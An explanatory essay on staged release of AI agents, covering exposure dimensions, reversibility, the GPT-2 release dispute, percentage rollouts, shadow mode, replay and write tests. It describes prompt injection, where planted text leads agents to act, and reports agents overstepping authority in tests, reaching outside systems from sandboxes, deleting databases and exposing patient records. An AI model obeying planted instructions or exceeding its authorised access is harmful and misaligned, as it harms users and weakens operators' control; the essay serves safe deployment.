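# Staged release of AI agents: widening real-world access one answered question at a time

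## AI agents, real effects and the idea of release in stages

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A language model on its own can draft an email to a supplier, while an agent with an email tool can also send it, read the reply and change the order. In a staged release, the organisation that runs the agent (its operator) starts by giving it narrow access to the outside world and widens that access in steps, checking each time whether the agent's behaviour justifies the next one. AI companies first tried this method on text-writing models. Applying it to agents means first considering what an agent can change.

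### What an agent can change

The model inside an agent produces text. Some of that text is formatted so that ordinary software can read it as a request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order or refund a customer 30 dollars. The software around the model picks out the request, checks it against any rules the operator has set, and passes it to the tool. The tool then acts on another system, using a credential that system accepts, such as a password, key or login token. The result goes back to the model as text, the model produces its next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

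Each part of an agent limits what it can do. The model determines what the agent will attempt and how competently. The tools determine which kinds of action it can take, and the credentials determine what it is permitted to do with those tools. For example, an agent with a database tool and a read-only login cannot alter a record, whatever the model produces. The surrounding software can refuse a request, cap an amount or hold an action until a person approves it.

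These limits have to be considered together. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool along with the login details, or a code-execution tool along with access tokens. Removing the Drive tool therefore changes very little if the browser stays logged in. An agent's real-effect access is the set of real effects it is technically able to cause at a given time. A written instruction to leave the Drive alone changes what the model is likely to attempt, but it does not reduce this access. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes a similar distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), where an agent's action-space depends mainly on its tools, while its autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on how far people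 are involved.

Agents' access has been growing. Stein collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and sorted them into tools for perception, reasoning and action. Action tools, which modify something outside the agent, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimates use from downloads, and a downloaded tool may never be used, so the figures are better evidence of what people equip agents to do than of what agents have done. General-purpose tools, such as control of a browser or a whole computer, drove the rise. They are also the hardest to limit, because an agent with a browser tool can reach whatever the logged-in user can.

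### Real effects and reversibility

A real effect is a change that an agent makes outside its test environment, such as a payment, a sent email or an altered record. Deleting a file inside a sandbox does not count. A sandbox is a computing environment that, if properly isolated, prevents the agent's actions from affecting any other system.

Real effects differ in how fully an operator can repair a mistake. The operator can undo some effects, such as a meeting moved to the wrong day or a changed record whose old value is still in the log. The operator can only compensate for others. If an agent refunds a customer who was owed nothing, the shop may fail to recover the money, but the loss has a known size and the shop can cover it from its own funds. Other effects are final. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, neither a payment nor a second email can undo the disclosure.

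Version 1.0 of IMDA's framework, which IMDA updated to version 1.5 in May 2026, has no middle class between reversible and irreversible actions and lists payments as irreversible, alongside permanent deletions and sent communications. The middle class seems worth keeping because a spending cap can limit the losses from actions in it. An operator who limits the size and number of refunds knows the largest possible direct loss before the agent issues the first one, whereas no comparable figure exists for a leaked file.

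The same action can also fall into different classes in different settings. Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases and agents that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes both to tools for irreversible actions. But a deleted database can be restored if there is a working backup, while the exposure of patient records can't be undone. Whether an action can be undone also depends on how much time has passed. A clerk can correct a wrong medical appointment in the morning, but by evening the patient may have missed a treatment.

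Even a read-only tool can change what an agent might do. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Stein points out that the attack needs both a way in, which the open web readily provides, and tools the agent can use to act on the instruction. So an operator who gives web search to an agent that can already send email lets strangers try to influence what it sends, even though the search tool adds no new action.

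### The dimensions of exposure

An operator can widen an agent's exposure to the world along at least six dimensions, and can move each of them separately. For a shop's customer-service agent they might look like this:

| Dimension | Narrow setting | Wider setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the agent | Ten trained employees | Any customer |
| Which tools it has | Order database | Order database, email and browser |
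| Which actions it may take | Read an order | Change or cancel an order |
| How large each action may be | Refunds up to $20 | Refunds up to $500 |
| How long it runs | A few minutes on one request | Overnight on a long task |
| How closely people review it | A person accepts every action | A person audits a sample afterwards |

A percentage rollout, in which a company gives a new version to a growing share of users, changes only the number of users. IMDA recommends controlling a rollout by users, tools and the systems the agent is exposed to, and suggests beginning with trained users and lower-risk internal systems. It also describes four degrees of human involvement. A person may approve every step, approve only significant steps such as a payment, approve only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or just observe and audit later.

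Running time is easy to overlook because a longer run needs no new tool or user. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. Even though use was limited and internal to the company, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access.

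The effects of the dimensions also multiply. If an office's purchasing agent may place 40 orders a day of at most $50 each, and somebody checks the orders every evening, the agent can commit at most $2,000 between checks. Checking weekly instead raises that to $14,000, even though the users, tools and cap stay the same. An operator who widens several dimensions at once will also struggle to tell which change caused a new failure.

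### Stages, questions and gates

A stage is a period of use with fixed limits on users, tools, permitted actions, running time and human review. The limits can be so tight that the software carries out none of the actions the agent proposes. Before the stage begins, the operator writes down a named question and must use the stage to answer it before widening access. At the end, the operator decides whether to widen, hold or reduce access. This decision is called the stage gate. Widening an agent's real-effect access is a promotion, and reducing it is a demotion. OpenAI's pause was therefore a demotion, and the return of limited access was a promotion.

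In one stage, the shop's agent might propose refunds while an employee accepts or rejects each one. The named question for this stage might be how often the agent proposes a refund to someone who is owed nothing. A low rate would give some support for letting the agent issue refunds of the same kind and size by itself, but not for adding an email tool, because the stage produced no evidence about what the agent would write to customers.

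### The GPT-2 release and the dispute about it

The best-known early case of staged release was GPT-2, a language model rather than an agent, trained to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The company published a much smaller version and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not announce a "staged release" until May. It published four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes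 the intervals as time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI gathered evidence during those intervals. In August it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the largest model. By November it had results from a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small gain from the second-largest to the largest made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest. Other findings were reasons for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of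 misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI published the full model. It had not said in its posts what credibility score, detection rate or number of misuse cases would make it stop, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence affected the decision. Other groups had released larger models since August, and OpenAI said it kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, had similarly told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was generating one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) later defined staged release as gradual release over a predetermined amount of time. Under that definition, developers can widen access on schedule even if nobody has learned anything from the earlier stages.

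Opinion split immediately. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw a bid for publicity that damaged scientific openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms.

OpenAI reopened the argument in March 2025 with *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from their use and adjusting the safeguards. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, objected publicly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan,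 2025) reported his view that the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this had depended on expecting a leap. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he read the new account as implying that a company should keep releasing systems unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

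The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the reasons for the caution. The February announcement discusses fake news, impersonation and spam, and does not mention a sudden leap to general intelligence. The documents also support his account of the sequence from May onwards. OpenAI's later account varies on this point. Its page says that the company "initially" didn't release the model, but the version that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* lacks that word. It is harder to judge whether the caution was excessive. OpenAI would have seen little misuse if GPT-2 was harmless, but also if the delay had given people time to prepare, or if the misuse happened out of sight. It had not designed any stage to distinguish between these explanations.

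### From writing text to taking actions

The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 depended on people publishing or sending the model's text, so the company had to ask what others would do with the model. Agents raise that question too, along with the question of what the system itself will do with the operator's credentials when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In Stein's comparison, an erring agent that has only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but a person must still act on the deception.

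Agents suit staged release better than GPT-2 did in several respects. OpenAI could not recall a model once people had downloaded it, so it could hold or widen access but never reduce it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes a worse case, the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developer offered hosted access before publishing the model; the model leaked after 12 days. The operator of a hosted agent, by contrast, can withdraw a tool or a credential within hours. OpenAI also released a different model at each stage, so experience with the 774-million-parameter model was only indirect evidence about the 1.5-billion-parameter one. An agent's operator can keep the model fixed and widen only its access. Misuse of GPT-2 would have taken place on other people's computers, while an agent's requests to its tools can pass through software that logs each one for the operator.

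But a stage with real effects can itself do damage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully mitigated it. His objection is strongest for effects that cannot be undone, since moving an agent back a stage does not recover a leaked file. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in the same article that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. An operator who moves from approving every action to approving none has made a large change, even if the model is the same.

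Both objections concern how much additional access the evidence can justify. The thesis to test is that an agent's access should widen only as far as an answered question supports. This could fail in practice if the most important questions need more trials than an operator can run, or if the limits that make a stage safe also hide failures until the operator lifts those limits.

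## Why a small share of users does not mean a small risk

Software companies routinely use percentage rollouts to limit the damage from a faulty release, and cloud providers now recommend them for AI agents too. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, pairs a gradual rollout with an automatic return to the old version. The method catches many faults, but its assumptions about what a failure does often don't hold for an agent that can write to real systems.

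### How a percentage rollout works

Suppose a shop is replacing version 1 of its order software with version 2. Engineers run both versions, and routing software sends a random 1% of requests to version 2 and the rest to version 1. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, calls the part of the service that gets the new version the "canary", after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. The rest of the service is the control.

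Both groups receive requests during the same hours and from the same mix of customers, so any clear difference in their results probably comes from the new version. Monitoring software compares the groups on a few metrics, such as error rate and response time. Google suggests using at most a dozen and avoiding those that fluctuate for unrelated reasons, because engineers learn to ignore a comparison that keeps raising false alarms.

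If version 2 does clearly worse, the routing software sends all traffic back to version 1, which engineers call a rollback. If the two do about equally well, version 2's share of traffic rises to perhaps 5%, then 25%, then 100%, with a new comparison each time. Google prefers to judge the new version by unmistakable signs such as crashes while the share is small, and leaves subtler metrics for later, when there is more data.

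Google illustrates how a staged release limits damage with the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If everybody gets that version, 20% of all requests fail, but if only 5% of the traffic goes to it, 1% fail. The damage is proportional to the traffic exposed, as long as engineers notice and reverse the fault equally fast in both cases.

In a footnote, Google limits this calculation to availability (whether the service responds) and excludes incidents "such as a data leak". That exclusion matters much more for an agent with an email account than for a price-lookup page. The calculation works when one failure does little harm, failures become visible quickly, restoring the old version also restores the old state, and risk grows in proportion to the share of users.

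### How much harm one failure does

In Google's example, a customer whose request fails sees an error page and tries again. An agent that fails can do much more harm, for example by closing the wrong account or sending a contract to a competitor. Releasing the agent to a smaller share of users makes these failures rarer, but the worst outcome of each task is just as bad.

Giving a new version of an agent to a small share of users does not make the risk small, because random assignment decides which tasks go to the new version and has no effect on that version's credentials. If version 2 has a login that can delete a shop's customer database and receives 1% of tasks, it could delete every customer's record during any one of them, including the records of customers who never used version 2.

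Google accepts that some code is too dangerous to test with artificial traffic. For example, invented requests to a billing system might cause card companies to charge real customers. An agent with payment tools runs this kind of code as part of its normal work.

### How soon failures show

A broken web server usually returns an error code within seconds, but an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person produces none, because the email tool worked. Error codes and response times, the metrics that Google rates most highly for its example web service, could therefore look normal all week while an agent makes such mistakes.

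AWS also recommends measuring an agent's behaviour, including how accurately it completes tasks and chooses tools, and blocking a release that misses set thresholds. These measures are more relevant to the problem, but somebody has to know the right outcome of a task before they can score it. Establishing the right outcome is easy for a prepared test but often slow for live work.

For long jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. For an agent, it seems sensible to include the time until somebody could notice a mistake. Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices and the accountants check payments at the end of each month. A duplicate payment made on the 3rd may stay hidden for almost four weeks. An operator who moves from 1% to 100% within a week would have the agent paying every invoice before anyone had checked its first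 payments.

### Restoring software and undoing effects

A rollback changes which version handles the next task. AWS says an automated rollback can restore the previous version within minutes, and advises teams to practise it. None of the rollback steps AWS describes deals with payments or messages the withdrawn version has already sent.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for deciding when an agent may keep changes to its own prompts, tools or memory. Lonkar notes that restoring an earlier configuration cannot undo irreversible actions outside the system. Operators should therefore identify those actions before enabling them, and prepare compensating transactions where possible.

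Restoring the old version may not undo the new version's changes, even inside the operator's own systems. Suppose version 2 of the shop's agent enters wrong delivery addresses for three days before anyone notices. The operator switches back to version 1, which then sends parcels to those addresses. The shop has to correct the records separately. Version 1 may also keep using notes that version 2 wrote in the agent's memory. Lonkar suggests restoring a saved copy of the memory as part of the rollback.

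A fast rollback does limit how many more errors occur, which is valuable when errors are small and frequent.

### Whether risk grows with the share

Suppose one task in 1,000 ends in a severe error and the agent handles 100,000 tasks a week. A 1% rollout then covers 1,000 tasks a week. If p is the chance of a severe error in one task, the chance that the task avoids one is 1 − p. If errors are independent of each other, the chance that all n tasks avoid one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one severe error is therefore

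1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Share of tasks | Tasks per week | Expected severe errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% |

The expected number of errors does rise in proportion to the share of users, so a 1% rollout avoids 99 out of every 100. That is the number that matters for errors the operator can absorb, such as small mistaken refunds. The last column matters more for an error that must not happen even once, and the operator has already accepted most of that risk at 1%.

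Going slower doesn't solve the problem. The operator could keep the weekly chance of a severe error down to 1% by allowing only ten tasks a week, but observing 1,000 tasks would then take almost two years, and the chance of at least one severe error in that time would again be 63%.

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and a real agent might do much better. At one in 100,000, the chance of a severe error in the 1% week falls to about 1%. But the operator doesn't know the rate in advance, and even at one in 1,000, 37% of such weeks would pass without a severe error. One clean week is therefore weak evidence of a low rate, and the operator needs a confidence bound to tell which rates it rules out.

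The table is also accurate only if each failure stays within its own task. Google warns that the canary and the control often share databases and networks, and that a response from the new version can alter a customer's next request, which the old version may then handle. An agent that writes to shared records can cause such spillover all the time. If version 2 enters wrong stock levels, version 1 will promise customers goods that the shop doesn't have. The damage then reaches the other 99% of customers, and comparing the two groups understates it because both get worse. Google recommends checking results against fixed standards as well as against the control, which makes the damage easier to detect but doesn't contain it.

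### Failures with a common cause

Copies of an agent are less independent than the formula assumes. They run on the same model with the same instructions, and many may read the same web page. If someone plants a prompt injection on that page, several copies could fail on the same day.

A small rollout is more likely to miss severe errors when they occur together. Suppose the average is still one severe error per 1,000 tasks, but all of the errors come from attacks. In one week out of 20, an attacker plants an instruction on a page that the agent reads in 2% of tasks, and every copy that reads the page follows the instruction. A 1% rollout then has a 95% chance of a week with no severe errors and a 5% chance of a week with about 20. An operator who spends one week each at 1%, 5% and 25% has an 86% chance of reaching full release without seeing a severe error. If errors were independent and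 had the same average rate, that chance would be practically zero. After full release, a week with an attack would produce about 2,000 severe errors.

Some copies would probably not obey. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in the company's safety tests. The average doesn't show whether the remaining 0.21% were occasional lapses against many different attacks or a few attacks that nearly always worked. Copies would tend to fail together only in the second case. People who attacked OpenAI's Dots agents, which run on Astra, often found their successes hard to reproduce, which is some evidence for occasional lapses.

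Attackers may also pay more attention to an agent once it is widely used, so a week without attacks at 1% of users is weak evidence about attacks at 100%. A single cause can also affect many agents without an attacker. For example, a supplier that switches its price file from dollars to cents could mislead every purchasing agent at once.

### Release by customer group or subscription tier

Companies also release to groups they choose. In a ring rollout, a company might start with its own staff, move on to volunteers and finish with all customers. In a tier rollout, customers' price plans determine when they get access. Neither method assigns people at random, so the early users may differ from the later ones in ways that affect the results. Often there is also no comparable control group, so the company has to compare behaviour before and after the release. Google considers this comparison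 risky because so much else changes over time.

Choosing the first users does let a company train them, ask them what went wrong, and leave out people who seem likely to misuse the system.

In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most advanced model, to only about 20 customers. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI restricted the preview at the request of the Trump administration, which approved the customers. The main concern was misuse, as officials feared that hackers could use such models to attack computer networks. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, but that unforeseen risks remained, especially if people combined the model with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

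That comes close to a named question, since one could ask what Sol can do once customers connect it to their own tools. But in the statements quoted in the press, OpenAI did not say what finding would delay wider access. TechCentral reported that the company promised further testing and called the preview a "short-term step" towards broader availability "in the coming weeks". So OpenAI had announced the next step and its rough date before the preview could produce any results. Restricting access to trusted customers was a reasonable precaution against hackers, but a poor way to learn about misuse, because those customers were the least likely to attempt it.

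About two weeks later, according to The Decoder, OpenAI received approval for a public rollout and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's (2026) release notes for business customers describe an agent that works across connected apps and files, can start tasks on a schedule, and lets the user approve important actions. Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got it on the web and on phones before Plus and Business users did, but everyone got it immediately in the desktop app. OpenAI therefore increased the number of people using the model and the range of things it could change for them at the same time. It could learn little about the effect of doing both from 20 selected customers.

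The release of Dots followed OpenAI's price list more closely. Dots are agents that keep working between conversations, each with its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced them on 29 September for adults on Business Premium and Pro, which starts at $100 a month, although Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported that on 19 November OpenAI began a test with a small number of subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, and opened Dots to all Business Standard users. The general rollout to Plus began on 2 December and included the European countries initially excluded.

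Before the September launch, OpenAI did answer the question of whether its safeguards were sufficient for public release. Its leadership determined that they were, after tests that included 16,600 malicious emails, none of which succeeded. But that judgement applied to the whole public launch and was not a safety reason to treat a $100 subscriber differently from a $20 one.

The public record contains no comparable question for the step to Plus. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads ChatGPT engineering, wrote in November that he looked forward to "continued feedback" and was hearing more praise for the agents' proactivity. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* suggested that computing costs might explain the restriction to expensive plans, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Limited capacity would be a good reason to release by price, but it would also mean that OpenAI was using the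 tiers to address a commercial question. OpenAI may have had safety criteria that it didn't publish.

A Dot's risk of overstepping may depend much more on how many tasks it has done than on how many other people subscribe. In its own tests, OpenAI gave a Dot a first task, a series of related tasks and a final task, and changed what the Dot was authorised to do along the way, often without saying so. With five tasks in between, 8.6% of runs contained an action that went beyond the intended task, and with ten, 19.7% did. These were moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and OpenAI saw no severe breaches. A Dot that works for months will go through far more than ten tasks. OpenAI could have used the autumn to ask how often Dots exceeded their authority after two months of real use. Neither Engadget nor Mynavi News mentioned such a figure in their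 reports on the December expansion.

Exposure was also changing in ways other than the number of users. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026), by December OpenAI had made Dots ask users less often to confirm actions they had already permitted. Dots could also enter saved passwords on supported websites with the user's approval. OpenAI partly offset the lighter review by adding a screen for following and cancelling a Dot's tasks, but people who joined in December still received an agent with wider access than the one Pro subscribers first tried. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* found few differences between the plans apart from usage caps and text messaging, so a cheaper plan does not seem to mean a less powerful Dot.

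The limits that reduce what a Dot can change have little to do with price. They protect each subscriber equally, however many there are. Tom's Guide lists several from the September launch. A Dot looking for useful work on its own initiative has read-only access to connected apps, automatic checks screen actions that could affect the user's accounts, and some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, are left to the user. When OpenAI added text messaging in October, it allowed each Dot to text only its own user.

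### What percentage rollouts do well

Percentage rollouts are still a useful tool. Google attributes most of its incidents to changes in software or configuration, and canaries are designed to find faults in such changes. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens releases over 80% of its service updates this way, and they credit the method with significant gains in reliability. These are companies' accounts of their own systems. They concern ordinary software, but agents contain plenty of that too.

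A new version of an agent might take twice as many steps per task, send badly formatted requests to its tools or cost three times as much to run. Such faults occur often, show up within hours and do little damage each time, so a 1% or 5% trial should find them with little harm. Rollouts also reveal load problems if they run during busy periods, because many performance faults appear only under heavy traffic.

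A percentage rollout works best inside a stage, where the limits on the agent's actions stay fixed. Lonkar suggests that splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For one that changes records, Lonkar prefers human approval or shadow mode, in which the agent works on real inputs and the software records its proposed actions without carrying them out. Lonkar tested the paper's statistics only in simulation, so this recommendation is based on reasoning rather than trial results. But it fits the arithmetic, because a single task can do little harm when the agent cannot write to anything.

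Suppose the shop's agent drafts replies and employees decide whether to send them. The shop could give a new model version 5% of the drafting and compare how often employees accept its drafts, how long they take to correct them and what each draft costs. If the new version does at least as well as the old one, it can take over all the drafting. The shop would still need a different test before letting either version send replies by itself.

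## Stages defined by what the agent's actions can change

A shop that wants its agent to send replies by itself has to learn things that a comparison of drafts can't reveal, such as whether the email tool attaches the right file and what customers write back. It can learn them in stages, each of which lets the agent's actions change a little more than before. The usual sequence looks like this:

| Stage | What the software carries out | A question the stage can answer | A question it leaves open |
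|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Actions inside a reconstruction of an old case | How well would the agent have handled cases whose outcome the operator knows? | How well does it handle today's cases? |
| Shadow mode | Reading of live data, but no writes | What would the agent do with today's work? | What would happen next? |
| Write test | Writes to a copy or other non-production target | Do the agent's writes work as intended? | Were they the right writes to make? |
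| Per-action approval | Real actions that a person has accepted | How do customers and other systems react? | What would the agent do without a reviewer? |
| Small, reversible actions without review | Real actions of listed types, up to a cap | How often does the agent err when nobody checks first, and do repairs work? | How would it handle larger cases? |
| Larger or irreversible actions | Real actions with a higher cap or no undo | Does the error rate stay the same when the stakes rise? | How bad is a failure that hasn't happened yet? |

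### GitHub's version of the sequence

GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, publishes unusually concrete guidance on such a sequence. Its Agentic Workflows let an agent do routine work, such as sorting bug reports (issues) or proposing code changes (pull requests). GitHub (2026) opened them for public preview in June. According to GitHub's *gh aw*, the agent can only read by default. When it requests a write, the software stores and validates the request, and a separate job with its own limited permissions applies it. The operator can therefore decide what happens to each write without altering the agent.

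In GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a new workflow starts in report-only mode. It then moves to "staged mode", in which the software shows each requested write to the project's maintainers without carrying it out. If the maintainers need to see the writes work, the agent next writes to a temporary, non-production project, a step GitHub calls "shadow evaluation". After that, the same workflow may write to the live project.

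These names differ from common usage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, uses "shadow mode" for an agent that investigates live incidents while only people may make changes. By that definition, GitHub's staged mode is shadow mode, and GitHub's shadow evaluation is a write test.

GitHub stresses that a preview and a write test can't replace each other. A preview shows what the workflow would do, which is usually enough if the main worry is the quality of the agent's decisions, while a write test shows whether the real write path behaves correctly. Zhao and colleagues reverse the order, putting sandbox tests before shadow mode. Either order works, because neither stage changes anything in production.

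### Containment before the first stage

Replay and write tests both let the agent run tools, on the assumption that those tools can't reach anything real. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether a company's agent is ready for use, makes this assumption at the lowest of its five readiness levels. An experimental agent at that level stays in a sandbox without access to production systems or sensitive data. But in 2026, agents from more than one AI laboratory reached outside systems during tests. Containment therefore needs its own named question, such as whether anything in the test environment can connect to an outside system or holds a working credential for one.

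Good test results don't show whether the environment is sealed, because an agent that never tries to leave will score the same either way. The operator has to inspect the environment itself before running the agent in it.

### Replay of past cases

In a replay, the agent works on an old case inside a reconstruction of the systems as they were at the time. The operator already knows how the case ended and doesn't have to wait for slow errors to surface. If accountants have found every duplicate among last March's invoices, the agent can process the same invoices today and the operator can count its mistakes within the hour. The operator can also run one case ten times, or give it to two versions of the agent.

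Reconstructing the old workspace is the hard part, because a log records what each tool returned but leaves out the files that nobody opened. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes software that does this for coding agents. It rebuilds the workspace, repeats the original tool calls, compares each result with the recorded one and repairs the workspace where they differ. A perfect match shows that the reconstruction is right along the path the original agent took, but it could still be wrong if a new agent opens a file that the original did not open.

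New agents do take different actions from those in recorded runs. *The Replay Gap* (2026) examined runs in which a different model took over partway through a recorded task. Replay up to the switch was almost perfect, with one mismatch in 11,702 actions. Even so, in one set of runs the actions after an early switch had an average edit distance of 0.91, where 0 means identical sequences and 1 means entirely different ones. The average for matching runs without a switch was 0.19. The new model's actions may have been just as good, but a recording contains no results for actions that nobody took. Scoring a new agent against recorded steps therefore partly measures how much it resembles the old one.

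Past answers can also be wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an audit of test tasks in which the stored answer contradicted the request in 38% of the cases that the auditors could verify. A shop's archive will also contain refunds that employees should have refused. Zhao and colleagues point out that production records over-represent detected and documented cases, so the errors in the archive will mainly be ones that somebody noticed. Replay is therefore better for ruling out a poor agent than for showing that a good one is ready.

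### Shadow mode and its limits

Because shadow mode uses live cases, the operator can compare the agent's proposals with employees' later decisions. GitHub advises saving each proposal when the agent makes it, rather than reconstructing it from logs, and recording who made any later correction. An edit by another automated tool, for instance, is poor evidence that the agent was wrong. GitHub's *Staged Mode* suggests adjusting the workflow and repeating the preview until the output "looks correct", so the operator must define the question more precisely.

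Reading can have real effects too. A web search that quotes a customer's complaint passes the complaint to the search provider. Shadow mode therefore needs limits on outgoing requests as well as on writes.

Shadow mode suits one-step decisions, such as which team should handle a bug report or whether a customer is owed a refund. It is much weaker for long tasks. Suppose an AI purchasing agent handles a late delivery by emailing the supplier, reading the reply, and then either accepting a new date or cancelling the order and buying elsewhere. In shadow mode the agent never sends the email, so there is no reply for it to act on.

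Once one of the agent's actions isn't executed, nobody responds to it, and the world no longer matches the agent's plan. If the action was a message to a supplier, the operator can end the run there, but this tests only the first step. Another model could invent the supplier's reply, but the result then depends on how realistic that reply is. Or the operator could give the agent the reply that an employee received, which may answer a question the agent didn't ask.

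GitHub's design probably reduces this problem within a single run. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent that requests a write receives an identifier confirming only that the software has recorded the request. The agent doesn't wait to see the result, so its run should unfold in much the same way whether or not the write later happens. But the next run does depend on whether the write happened. If the agent proposed closing an issue on Monday and the write didn't happen, the issue is still open on Tuesday, and the agent may propose closing it again.

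Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem and have measured it. In an open-loop test, the software plans a route through a recorded drive but doesn't steer. In a closed-loop test, it steers a simulated car, and its driving determines what it meets next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why the two tests' results differ, two of which apply equally to office agents. An open-loop test covers only the situations an expert driver got into, and the other cars in a recording can't respond to what the software would have done.

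This can distort release decisions. *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares 12 updated versions of a driving planner with the original. All 12 scored lower on all four closed-loop measures. But six stayed closer to the recorded path on average than the original did, so a gate based on that distance would have approved those six. One update brought the planned path 1.5 metres closer to the recording while its closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

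Some of these losses may have been due to chance. Two gates of this kind together approved seven different versions, and only three of the seven were detectably worse in closed-loop driving. A stricter gate that allowed for statistical uncertainty approved two versions on one open-loop measure and none on another.

Open-loop tests are still informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between open-loop and closed-loop scores on a pair of widely used benchmarks. It suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from small deviations that don't matter in a four-second test but add up over a drive of several minutes, for example when a car misses a green light. A high correlation makes a test useful for ranking candidates, but a gate has to decide whether one candidate is good enough. *ContinualDrive* is evidence that a test can rank candidates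 well and still get that decision wrong.

The figures come from driving planners and may not carry over to office agents, but a simple calculation suggests the effect could be large. Suppose that during a shadow test an operator returns the agent to the employee's path after every step, and 98% of its proposals are right. If errors are independent, the agent has a 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67 chance of completing a 20-step task without one. About a third of tasks would contain an error, and the agent would then have to continue from a situation it never faced in the shadow test.

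### Write tests

In a write test, the agent makes real changes, but to a copy or another target that nobody relies on. GitHub's *TrialOps* describes a command that creates a temporary private project, runs the workflow and puts any issues, comments or pull requests there. The command can first copy the real project's contents so that the agent analyses the actual code, and it can repeat a run to check whether the results are consistent. The operator still has to check where the writes will go, because one option creates real issues and pull requests in whichever project the operator names.

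Tests that let the agent write reveal faults that a preview can't. The agent may lack permission to add a label, or two runs that start in the same minute may both open an issue about the same bug. GitHub recommends this stage for such problems and for when maintainers need to inspect the finished result instead of the agent's stated intention.

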